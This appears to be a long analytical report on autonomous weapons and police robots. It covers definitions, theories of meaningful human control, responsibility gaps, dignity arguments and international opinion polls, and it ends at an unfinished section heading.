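# Public Expectations of Security and Human Control in Automated Weapons and Policing

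## What armed robots and police robots do, and what people expect of them

Armed forces and police departments use a growing number of machines that sense their surroundings, process that information and act on it. Warships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could aim. Police officers steer robots towards suspected bombs, fly drones to emergency calls and, in some places, let wheeled robots patrol alone. Governments and manufacturers say these machines keep people safe, while critics fear that the machines will take decisions about force away from people. The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch, in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), expects police forces as well as armies to use autonomous weapons.

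### Force and decision

The systems differ in whether they can use force and in how much they decide without a person. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a survey of nine countries, sorts military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) by the same two differences.

A bomb-disposal robot normally ranks low on both. An officer steers it from a distance, and the robot at most avoids obstacles or helps grip objects by itself, as Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari describe in *Regulating Police Robots*. Yet in 2016, police in Dallas attached explosives to such a robot and used it to kill an active shooter, with people making every decision.

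Knightscope's K5 patrol robot has the reverse combination. It can patrol unsupervised, but it carries cameras and thermal sensors rather than weapons. Face-recognition software, which a manufacturer may build into a patrol robot, compares a face with stored images and proposes a match. An officer then decides whether to stop or arrest the person. The software is therefore a decision-support system, which recommends suspects, targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person.

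A target-recommendation system does similar work in war. It picks out possible targets for air strikes or suggests ways to attack during a battle, and a commander accepts or rejects the suggestion. The software cannot fire a weapon, but its output directly informs decisions to kill. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, treats such software separately from autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

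The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once a person has activated it. Its sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or radar signals. The weapon attacks when these readings match a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, such as a type of military vehicle. The person who activated the weapon therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Autonomous weapons don't have to use AI; land mines fit the definition, as do some of the close-range guns that defend ships against missiles. The ICRC says militaries now mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where no civilians are present, and a human operator watches almost all of them in real time.

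Remotely piloted drones fall outside the definition as long as a person chooses the target and fires, a distinction made for general readers in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Other cases are disputed. States have no agreed international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, and the US military's directive on autonomy in weapons excludes mines. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, argued that a definition wide enough to cover many existing weapons must be wrong, because public concern is about future machines. This is a practical problem for anyone studying opinion, because two people may both reject "autonomous weapons" while one pictures a walking robot soldier and the other a missile shield.

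### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussions use the image of a loop to describe how a person and a machine divide the work. The examples below come from Scharre and Horowitz.

A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve each use of force. A fighter pilot who fires a homing missile at an enemy aircraft is in the loop because the pilot chose the target, even though the missile steers itself and the pilot may be unable to call it back.

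A human is *on the loop* when they can only watch the system and stop it. Patriot, an American air-defence system, can select and fire at incoming missiles while its operators supervise. In 2015 at least 30 countries had or were developing defences of this kind, because an attack can leave too little time for a person to approve each shot. The same lack of time weakens supervision, since operators may be too late to prevent a wrong shot and only able to stop the ones that would follow.

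Humans are *out of the loop* when they have no part in the decision once the system is running. Harpy, an Israeli weapon, flies over a wide area searching for enemy radars and dives into one that fits its program. The people who launched it do not know which radar it will hit.

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) attributes the appeal of the loop image to its simplicity. But the image is also imprecise. A machine may do one task alone and wait for a person at the next, so "out of the loop" means little unless the task is named. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a toaster and a land mine have equally simple switches, and both run without a human after activation.

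A person's place in the loop does not show how much that person can influence the result. Human Rights Watch, in *Losing Humanity* (2012), counted a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter. Jungherr and colleagues argue that a person formally in the loop must also understand what the system is doing, be able to step in and answer for the outcome. Diplomats and scholars call this requirement "meaningful human control".

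### Whose safety improves

Armed robots and police robots most clearly benefit soldiers and police officers, who can keep their distance while a machine approaches a bomb or a barricaded gunman. Even Human Rights Watch, which wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, acknowledges that they would reduce military casualties. The political scientist Charli Carpenter polled 1,000 Americans in 2013 and reported in Good Authority that supporters of autonomous weapons mainly cited protecting American troops and national security.

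Fewer mistaken killings would benefit civilians in a war, and suspects and bystanders in a police operation. The US government argued in a 2018 white paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. For the police, the argument depends on distance, because an officer who is not in danger can hold fire while a situation is unclear. A robot can also get close enough to an armed person to use a Taser, which an officer often cannot. Isaacs and colleagues describe a drone operator in Chula Vista, California, who responded to a report of a man waving a gun, saw that the "gun" was a lighter and warned the officers on their way. One case cannot establish how often drones prevent a shooting. Carpenter found almost no Americans who expected autonomous weapons to spare foreign civilians, so an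 argument that matters a good deal to governments hardly figured in the public's reasons.

Patrol robots could, in theory, benefit residents and property owners by deterring crime, since they can make the police visible in more places and at more hours than officers can cover. Knightscope claims that crime reports fell by 46 percent when police in Huntington Park, California, used its K5 robot. Isaacs and colleagues distrust the figure because vendors' claims often aren't independently verified and the local police chief could point to few arrests that the robot had led to.

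Finally, military advantage goes to states and their commanders. An autonomous weapon needs no radio link to an operator, so it could keep working where an enemy jams communications. It can also react faster than a person can decide. Unlike the other gains, this one shrinks as soon as the enemy has the same weapon. American officials have said that the United States may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

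### What people fear

Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that leaders may go to war more readily if robots spare them from risking their own troops, and that civilians caught in the fighting would then carry more of the burden. Isaacs and colleagues have a related concern about police robots. They fear that operators may find it easier to hurt a suspect they see only on a screen. Supporters of armed police robots expect distance to have the opposite effect, because an officer who is not afraid can think more clearly. Isaacs and colleagues call for more research on how remote operators make decisions, and trials could answer this question.

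Both sides of the argument over judgement and mercy also agree that a machine has no emotions. Supporters expect a weapon without fear or anger to harm fewer civilians. Human Rights Watch replied that it would lack compassion as well, and that a dictator could send it against crowds that human troops might refuse to fire on. The organisation also doubted that a robot could tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, because that requires understanding the person's intentions. Better technology could in principle remove this doubt, but no improvement in accuracy would resolve the objection about compassion. Researchers therefore distinguish *principled opposition*, which rejects machines deciding on life and death whatever the results, from *outcome-based opposition*, which depends on expected errors, casualties or effectiveness.

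Worry about error is largely outcome-based. According to a Congressional Research Service note (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence but that today's most advanced AI is too unreliable to run them fully. The ICRC is particularly concerned about weapons whose software keeps learning after activation, because the user cannot predict or explain what they will do. Police robots can fail in more ordinary ways, such as a drone falling on someone, and there is a risk that an outsider hacks an armed one. Software trained on biased records can also repeat that bias. For example, a robot that looked for traffic offences where officers had recorded most of them would return to the neighbourhoods that officers already watched.

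When an autonomous weapon goes wrong, there may be nobody to blame. Human Rights Watch considered whether the commander who deployed the weapon, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot could be held responsible. It would be hard, and arguably unfair, to hold any of the first three liable for an attack that none of them chose, and punishing a robot makes no sense. Scholars call this a *responsibility gap*. Remote-controlled police robots can produce a milder form of it, because several officers watching the same screen may share a decision and each feel less responsible for it.

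A robot that patrols a square to deter thieves also films everyone who crosses the square. If it reads number plates, it can help build a lasting record of where people pray, see a doctor or attend meetings. Isaacs and colleagues expect people who know this to hold back from exercising their rights. Poorer neighbourhoods and communities of colour may be watched more than others, because American police have tended to deploy new technology more heavily there.

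### Opinions without experience, and the Martens Clause

Most people have never seen the systems pollsters ask them about. Jungherr and colleagues note that people encounter military AI only indirectly and are unlikely to judge a particular weapon on technical grounds, so they rely on more familiar beliefs. Some may reason from the AI in everyday products, others from the idea of a machine deciding who dies or from their general views about military force. A patrol robot on a campus lets more people see a robot first-hand, but they learn little from it about how police would use an armed one.

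Opinions formed in this way could nevertheless carry legal weight in war. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, the great powers wanted a treaty on the rights and duties of occupying armies, but smaller states thought the proposed rules protected civilians too little. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens settled the dispute with a clause, now called the Martens Clause, for cases the treaty did not cover. Under the 1977 version, according to a 2018 Human Rights Watch study, fighters and civilians in such cases remain protected by legal principles based on long-standing custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". *The Martens Clause, Principles of Humanity, and Dictates of Public Conscience* (Meron, 2000) records that the Nuremberg courts relied on the clause and that the International Court of Justice has addressed it.

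The clause matters for autonomous weapons because no treaty deals with them specifically, though the general law of war applies to them. In November 2026, a United Nations-backed conference in Geneva agreed only to work on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, as the Associated Press reported in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

Lawyers read the clause in three ways. On the narrow reading, which powerful states have tended to prefer, the clause is only a reminder that customary law still binds governments. Human Rights Watch objects that this reading makes the words about humanity and conscience redundant. On the moderate reading, judges should interpret doubtful rules in light of humanity and conscience. Only the broad reading makes public conscience a source of law, so that a weapon could be illegal because it offends that conscience.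 Even a very large majority in a poll would therefore not settle whether a weapon is legal.

It is also unclear whether polls measure public conscience at all. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued on an ICRC blog (2017) that the relevant public is the whole world, which nobody knows how to poll reliably. He added that answers change with the wording of the question, few respondents know much about the weapons, and opinion can shift quickly. He would look for public conscience in the conclusions of open and inclusive debate instead of a count of opinions. Carpenter is more confident that researchers can measure conscience, by asking people for their reasons and checking whether those reasons are moral or self-interested. Her method addresses the complaint that a percentage alone doesn't measure conscience, but a sample of 1,000 Americans doesn't represent the global public Sparrow has in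 mind.

The clause is part of the law of war and gives no similar standing to opinions about ordinary policing. The public influences policing through politics. San Francisco, for example, revoked its approval of armed police robots after a backlash.

### Polls and survey experiments

Sparrow's remark about wording explains why researchers use two kinds of survey. One is a *poll*, which asks everyone the same question and counts the answers. In Carpenter's poll, respondents rated their support for autonomous weapons on a five-point scale and then explained their ratings in their own words. Such a poll can show how opinion divides and which reasons people give, but not whether a different description of the weapon would have changed their answers. People may also have come up with their reasons after making up their minds.

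A *survey experiment* gives randomly chosen groups different information and compares their answers. Suppose 1,000 people read about the same weapon, and a random half also read that it hits the wrong target less often than human crews do. If 30 percent of the group without that sentence approve of the weapon and 45 percent of the group with it do, the sentence raised support by about 15 percentage points, give or take six for sampling error. The researcher can attribute the difference to the sentence because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else.

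Researchers can also use a large survey to measure many attitudes at once and look for correlations among them, as Jungherr and colleagues did with 9,000 respondents. Without random assignment, such a survey cannot establish that one attitude causes another. Survey experiments can show cause and effect, but only for the information the researchers chose to supply, which respondents read in a few minutes without hearing anyone dispute it.

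## Theories of human control over the use of force

When a survey asks whether humans should stay in control of weapons, one respondent may take "control" to mean choosing every target and another may take it to mean switching a machine on. Campaigners, defence analysts and philosophers have argued since 2013 about how much control is enough to be "meaningful". States agree that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, the agreement goes no further, and even supporters of "meaningful human control" differ over what it requires.

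### From a campaign phrase to a definition

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" during a dispute over British policy. Article 36, a British group that campaigns to prevent harm from weapons, thought two official positions conflicted. Ministers had promised parliament that weapons would always operate under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence note called it only "a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The note said this would be legal if the system properly assessed the rules of war.

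The promise ruled out very little, because a person always sets some limits on a machine's mission. A minister relied on this point in a June 2013 debate, saying that some defensive systems could already run in automatic mode but that a person always set the parameters (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013).

In addition to parameters, Article 36's paper required *information*, *action* and *accountability* for each individual attack. The operator and the planners had to know about the target area, why someone or something had proposed a particular target, what the mission was for and what the weapon would do there. A person had to start the attack by a deliberate act, and the people who weighed the information and carried out the attack had to answer for the result. One attack could include several targets, but a machine that went on from one attack to the next would escape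 control if each attack needed a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control had to be more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, many people dropped the words about individual attacks. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that some now meant control over weapon systems and others control over their critical functions. The difference matters in practice because a general who approves the rules for a whole campaign has some control over the use of force but may know nothing about any single strike.

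Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), started from the way people already use weapons. They imagined a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. This person fires every shot but controls almost nothing. They compared this person with a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy too far away to see. The pilot also depends entirely on sensors and computers, but combines their output with knowledge of the missile and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful. The button-presser therefore lacks control because they exercise no judgement, not because they depend on a machine.

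The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, proposed a stricter standard, under which a commander needs full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a quick way to call off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre objected that soldiers have lacked full awareness since the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown stone. This is a good objection to requiring full awareness but a weaker one to requiring deliberation, because a stone does not select a new target after it is thrown.

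Horowitz and Scharre's own definition has three parts. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. Engineers must design and test the weapon, and instructors must train its operators, so that people can control it effectively. The third part places some of the control in design, testing and training, long before an attack. Horowitz and Scharre left open whether the standard was a new legal duty or only a way of complying with existing law. When CNAS (2015) presented the same ideas to diplomats, it took no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

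### Tracking and tracing

Words such as "informed" and "enough" still needed an explanation. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) looked for one in the philosophy of free will. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that a person is responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. The first requirement may not be met when an agoraphobic stays indoors while someone outside needs help, because he may see the reason to go out and still be unable to act on it. A brainwashed person does respond to reasons but doesn't meet the second requirement, since the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a weapon, its software and the people around it as one such process, and adapted the two requirements into two conditions for meaningful human control.

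*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against an action, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. To test for it, an evaluator first identifies whose reasons count and what they are. Suppose a commander wants to attack an enemy position but must spare civilians, so the presence of children there is a relevant fact. The evaluator then asks whether the attack would stop if children were there, and whether the system would avoid mistakenly reporting children if there were none. Finally, the evaluator asks whether the system's behaviour would also change if the commander no longer wanted the attack, for example because the enemy had agreed to a ceasefire.

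These "what if" questions come from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. They are a stricter test than checking past results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without mistakes, but had learned to recognise snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it did not track the difference between the animals. The condition does not require perfect reliability, and how much is enough depends on the purpose.

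*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognize that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be in command at the last moment. A drunk driver may have been incapable of controlling the car when it crashed, but is still responsible because they decided to drink before driving. Similarly, a person can be responsible for a weapon's action because they decided earlier to build or deploy it, provided they had both kinds of understanding when they made that decision.

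An organisation can fail this condition even if its members together have all the necessary understanding. Programmers may know a weapon's limits exactly but regard its use as the commander's business, while the commander may accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as a responsibility gap, because nobody has both kinds of understanding. They doubt that a commander's signature can close the gap. Drawing on Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, they list what a general would have to assess before sending out an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to follow the law in that particular place, the enemy's chances of hacking it and the training of the people who monitor it. A general who is required to consider all this may still not understand it.

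Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, an attack can be under meaningful human control and still be a crime. They accept that a commander has such control even when using a weapon for military advantage, knowing that it cannot comply with the law of war, because the weapon serves the commander's reasons and the commander understands it. Control of this kind makes it possible to blame someone fairly, but civilians also need the ordinary rules of war.

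### Sixty approvals an hour

A person can be in the loop and still lack control over the use of force. In a hypothetical case, software recommends 60 suspected fighters an hour for air strikes, and an operator must click "approve" before each strike. To keep up, the operator can spend an average of only one minute on each recommendation.

Suppose that software recommends 60 targets an hour and that a proper check takes ten minutes, because the operator must look at recent images, find out who else is in the building and learn why the software picked this person. One operator can then check six recommendations an hour, so checking all 60 would take ten operators. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, an average hour brings three wrong ones. Even if every check worked perfectly, a single operator would catch only a tenth of them and approve the other 2.7, which adds up to 27 wrong strikes in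 a ten-hour day. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, would make this worse, but the lack of time is enough to cause the failure. Jungherr and colleagues give a similar warning about military AI in general, that time pressure can leave oversight more formal than meaningful.

The software picks people whose phones are often in contact with the phones of known fighters. A doctor who treats the wounded has similar phone records, so the software would recommend the doctor too, even though the commander's reason for an attack is that the target is a fighter. An operator with time and information could correct this, but not one who has only a minute, a name, a map and a score. In that case, the process as a whole fails the tracking condition because it responds to phone records instead of to whether someone is fighting.

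The tracing condition also fails. The operator expects to take the blame for a wrong strike but has never learned the error rate. The engineers know the error rate but assume that the operator catches mistakes. The commander believes that somebody checks every target. After a wrong strike, investigators could easily find out who clicked, but blaming only that person would be unfair.

The commander could fix both failures by cutting the flow to six recommendations an hour, showing operators the grounds for each one, letting them refuse without penalty and learning the error rate. If the commander instead carried on after learning that most targets went unchecked, the commander could be held responsible, but the civilians would be no safer.

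### Control without a click

A missile defence system can have a good claim to be under human control even if nobody approves each shot. For example, a captain might switch on a ship's automatic anti-missile gun for two hours in waters closed to civil aircraft. The gun fires only at objects that fly low, very fast and straight at the ship. The captain wants to stop missiles and spare everything else. An airliner would fly higher and slower, so the gun would not fire at it. The system therefore tracks the captain's reason, as long as realistic tests have confirmed this behaviour. It also satisfies tracing, because the captain has trained with the gun, knows what its sensors cannot tell apart, chose the place and time, and accepts responsibility for what it hits. A crew member can also switch the gun off, if there is time.

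Much depends here on the place and the time. In 2013, Article 36 described a similar justification for existing guns of this kind, which is that the operator understands the sensors and controls where and for how long they work. Article 36 complained that British policy gave no guidance on how tight those limits had to be. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes a test with three factors: time, geography and discernment. The captain's gun could fail in a busy air corridor without any change to its software. Such a failure occurred early in the Iraq War of 2003, when a Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed their pilots. Horowitz and Scharre cite the incident as an example of a machine hitting targets that no human controller had chosen.

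Some writers want to extend the missile-defence reasoning to autonomous weapons in general. Roorda, for example, holds that NATO commanders can exercise control through the procedure they use to plan an attack and choose the means for it. On this view, following the procedure ensures that they send an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and commanders who ignore it are clearly at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control need not come at the last moment, but they do not accept that today's procedures will be enough for every future weapon. The disagreement depends largely on what can change between the last human decision and the shot. Very little of moral importance will change in two hours over a closed stretch of sea, but a family can walk into view on a city street in seconds, and a decision made at headquarters that morning cannot have allowed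 for them.

### Who answers for the machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) made the best-known argument for keeping people in charge. He imagined an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The AI has not malfunctioned. It has reasons, perhaps that prisoners would be a burden to guard. If a human had done this, a court would try them for a war crime.

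Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. To kill people without anyone answering for it is, he wrote, to treat them like vermin. Their families are entitled to know who took the decision and why. He then gave his reasons for ruling out each candidate, several years before Human Rights Watch went through a similar list:

- **The programmer** may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong people. And if the machine learns from experience, it may do things the programmer could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares the programmer to a parent whose children have left home.
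- **The commander** is the usual answer, because an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will go astray. Sparrow accepts this answer for existing weapons. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer would take the punishment for a choice somebody, or something, else made.
- **The machine** could be responsible only if people could punish it, which requires that it can suffer. A machine that suffered as people do would have a moral claim on them, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

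He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to be outside their commander's control but too immature to bear responsibility themselves.

Sparrow's argument depends on the word "chooses". If a weapon only follows rules that people wrote, it is comparable to artillery, and the officer who launches it takes a known risk. The argument is therefore strong against machines that learn and act in ways nobody foresaw, but weak against the captain's anti-missile gun. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, later published in the same journal as Sparrow's article, goes further and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle.

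Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, assigns responsibility for what autonomous weapons do through the military hierarchy, which already divides responsibility among people at different levels. This approach suits failures with several causes, such as a poor test followed by a reckless order. It helps less when everyone did their part reasonably well and the machine still did something monstrous. A senior officer could also promise in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. The blame would then surprise no one, but the promise would give the officer no more power to stop the machine from, say, killing surrendering soldiers, and it would not satisfy the tracing condition unless the officer also understood the machine.

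Sparrow expected military competition to push states into giving up the seemingly obvious remedy, human approval of each attack. He also recognized that approval may not solve the problem even while states still require it. A pilot whose display marks an aircraft as hostile relies on the computer's classification when deciding to fire, much like the operator with 60 targets an hour.

### Delegating the decision to kill

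The dignity argument applies even when the machine hits the right person and someone is held accountable. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro bases the case for a ban on human rights and humanitarian principles. He argues that people and states have a duty, in peace as well as war, not to authorize a machine to start using lethal force by itself. He and others insist that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

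Part of the argument for human control is legal. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to cause no civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to use only necessary force. Asaro interprets all three rules as implicitly requiring human judgement. Article 36 argued that proportionality requires a moral judgement because no formula fixes how many civilian deaths are excessive, and that the rules get their authority from people who could break them and choose not to. An opponent can reply that the rules require only a certain result, however an attacker reaches it. The texts alone don't settle this, because the people who wrote the older ones didn't have to consider a machine that could make the judgement.

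The remaining objections are moral. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to code and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. Yet human soldiers sometimes kill lawful targets out of hatred, and few people would call the attack itself unlawful for that reason. Older weapons pose an even greater difficulty, because a land mine cannot assess the worth of the person who steps on it and an artillery crew rarely knows whom its shells will kill. Amanda Sharkey (2018), who writes on robot ethics, concluded that other weapons also offend dignity and that the concept is ambiguous. She advised critics to combine several kinds of objection. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, by contrast, gives dignity first place. More accurate weapons would not weaken opposition on that ground, because it rests on principle.

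The dignity argument can distinguish autonomous weapons from artillery only if it concerns the people who kill more than what the victim experiences. A shell may kill as impersonally as an autonomous weapon, but someone at least decided to fire it at that place and time. This version of the argument explains why few people object on grounds of dignity to a gun that shoots down unmanned missiles. Tracking and tracing do not cover this concern, since a weapon aimed at people could satisfy both conditions and still break Asaro's rule.

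### Machines without fear or anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The case for ethical autonomy in unmanned systems* (2010) that the comparison with soldiers favours machines, contrary to what critics claimed. Frightened soldiers shoot too early and angry ones take revenge, whereas a machine need not protect itself and can wait until it is sure of its target. Arkin required only that machines obey the law of war better than people do, not that they be perfect. If soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians in an operation and machines would kill four, anyone who insists on human judgement has to justify the six additional deaths.

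The argument is right that machines lack fear, but a calm attacker still has to recognise a lawful target, and the claim that machines can do so needs evidence. Human Rights Watch and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey doubted that robots could, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed about the systems of 2018. They added that even a machine that could tell fighters from civilians would have to tell ordinary civilians from those who seem to have joined the fighting. This objection is outcome-based and applies to particular machines at a particular time.

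*Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) questions Arkin's comparison of the machine with a soldier who panics or rages. People have also killed on a large scale calmly and systematically, when an authority approved the killing, routine made it ordinary and the victims no longer seemed fully human. The article argues that autonomous weapons would strengthen all three conditions and weaken the moral restraint of the people who use them. If so, a lack of emotion would prevent some crimes and make others easier, and nobody can tell from theory alone which effect would be larger.

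Arkin's machine could still be under human control. The people who write its rules, test it against difficult cases and decide where to send it could satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions without approving each shot. This arrangement would meet the demand for control but would not answer Asaro's objection, and it would rely heavily on tests that resemble real fighting.

### When a robot faces the danger

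Police robots raise a problem that has no exact counterpart in war. Soldiers may generally attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, but police officers may use deadly force mainly to protect themselves or others from an immediate threat to life. A robot that replaces an officer has no life to defend, which removes a common justification for shooting, so applying the officer's rules to it unchanged would be a mistake. Isaacs and colleagues expect armed robots to require a systematic rethinking of the rules on force, and consider whether the rules for officers could extend to robots.

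A man alone in a house who fires at a police robot is damaging property. If the police used the robot to kill him, they would be taking a life to save a machine, when they could wait, keep talking or send another robot. A robot may even end the danger without killing anyone. In 2016, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used one to disarm a hostage-taker who had barricaded himself in.

If the man is about to shoot a hostage, the threat to life is immediate whether an officer or a robot is at the door. The justification for deadly force therefore remains, and it makes little moral difference whether an officer uses that force directly or through a robot.

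The hard case in between is a gunman who has already killed and is now cornered, with nobody in his line of fire unless officers go in after him. Supporters of armed robots can say that the police shouldn't have to send an officer into gunfire just to make the threat immediate. Opponents can answer that a robot allows the police to wait, and that force is unnecessary while waiting is safe. The opponents' argument seems better where the police can contain the gunman, and the supporters' where he might break out or set off a bomb. Police in Dallas used their explosive robot in 2016 after negotiations broke down, but the breakdown did not by itself show that waiting would have put anyone in danger.

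The tracking condition also requires the person at the controls to respond to a threat to life, not just to the shape of a gun. The drone operator in Chula Vista who recognised a lighter did this. A robot programmed to shoot anyone who raised a weapon would fail this condition, because it would also shoot a shopkeeper defending himself against a robber.

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) reports that Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an affront to human dignity. Taken literally, his statement covers robots that an officer steers, so it would rule out even the rescue of the hostage. The narrower self-defence argument would allow that rescue but forbid the police to kill to protect the robot.

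## Opinion polls on autonomous weapons

Pollsters have only a few lines to explain what human control requires, and what they include makes a large difference to the results. When they describe a weapon that picks and attacks targets by itself, opponents usually outnumber supporters. More people approve when pollsters ask about military AI in general or mention that a rival is building it.

### Six in ten opposed

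Charli Carpenter's 2013 poll of 1,000 Americans found 55 percent opposed to autonomous weapons and 26 percent in favour. In 2015 the Open Roboethics initiative, which studies the ethics of robots, ran an online survey open to anyone. About 1,000 people in more than 50 countries responded, and two-thirds of them wanted an international ban. People who seek out a survey on autonomous weapons probably have stronger views than most people, so the result describes only those who took part, and a larger sample recruited in the same way would have had the same problem.

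The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, commissioned the best-known polls from the market research company Ipsos. In January 2017, Ipsos found that 56 percent of respondents across 23 countries opposed autonomous weapons, 24 percent did not oppose them and 19 percent were unsure. In December 2018, the figures were 61, 22 and 17 percent across 26 countries, according to Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign. In December 2020, they were 62, 21 and 17 percent across 28 countries.

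The campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, concluded from the 2018 poll that public sentiment was "hardening". The rise in opposition did not come from adding new countries, because the three that joined that year, Colombia (73 percent opposed), Israel (41 percent) and the Netherlands (68 percent), averaged almost exactly the overall 61 percent. But Ipsos had also revised the question slightly, and some national results changed sharply. Opposition rose by 24 percentage points in China and 21 in Turkey, and fell by 10 in Russia. Two samples of 500 people can differ by about six points through chance alone, but not by 24. Either Chinese opinion changed greatly in under two years, or the new wording or a different mix of respondents had a large effect. When Ipsos repeated the 2018 survey in 2020, overall opposition hardly changed. The polls are better evidence that opposition was steady from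 2018 to 2020 than that it was growing before then.

Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the 2020 samples represented the general public in only 18 of the 28 countries. In the other ten, where fewer people were online, respondents were richer and better connected than most of the population, so the steady figure does not describe those countries as a whole.

### The question and the sponsor

In a 2018 poll, Ipsos told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of lethal autonomous weapons, and that these weapons could select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike current drones. It then asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. The description is accurate, but it suggested to people unfamiliar with the subject that the weapons raised serious moral questions, and Ipsos mentioned no possible benefits, such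 as fewer casualties or faster defences. Ipsos also did not specify a target, so it counted answers together even if respondents pictured very different weapons.

When Human Rights Watch, the poll's sponsor, announced the 2018 results, it wrote that three in five people opposed the *development* of autonomous weapons, although Ipsos had asked about their use. Someone may oppose using a weapon but still want their country to build it as a deterrent. Nothing suggests that Ipsos counted the answers wrongly, but a sponsor has more influence over the questions and how the results are presented to the public than over the count.

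Ipsos then asked the opponents what concerned them most. In 2018, 66 percent answered that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", and 54 percent that the weapons would be unaccountable. The answers in 2020 were nearly identical, and 42 percent also named technical failures. These are shares of the opponents, so about 40 percent of everyone polled in 2018 gave the moral reason. That figure is the best evidence of principled opposition in these polls, but it may be too high an estimate. The percentages add up to more than 100, so people could evidently give several reasons, and some who chose the moral one may also have been worried about errors. The poll does not show whether people who gave the moral reason would accept a reliable weapon with a clearly accountable commander.

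In 2020, similar shares of men and women opposed autonomous weapons (60 and 63 percent), but more men supported them (26 percent, compared with 16 percent of women) because more women were unsure. Opposition was 54 percent among people aged 18 to 35 and 68 percent among those aged 50 to 64.

### When a rival builds them first

In 2018 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked Americans whether their country should develop AI for warfare, and 30 percent said it should. When asked to suppose that adversaries were already doing so, 45 percent said it should. "AI for warfare" is a much wider category than autonomous weapons and includes software that analyzes satellite images. The 30 percent therefore cannot be compared directly with the 22 percent who did not oppose autonomous weapons in the Ipsos poll of the same year.

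A newer poll with narrower wording found a similar effect. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that in 2025, 48 percent of Americans opposed the development of "AI-enabled weapons" and 39 percent supported it. Opinion changed when the question supposed that another country was working on such weapons. Gallup, which conducted the poll with the nonprofit Special Competitive Studies Project, described support as conditional on other nations developing the weapons first. Axios said that American defence officials present the AI race in much the same way.

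Some opposition to building the weapons is therefore conditional. A person who thinks it wrong for a machine to kill has no obvious reason to change their mind because China disagrees, unless they want the weapon only as a deterrent. But a poll that mentions a rival can be as one-sided as one that mentions a moral review at the UN, because it gives people a reason to want the weapon without mentioning the harm an arms race might do. Survey experiments are a better way to measure which information changes people's opinions and by how much.

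### Six uses of military AI in nine countries

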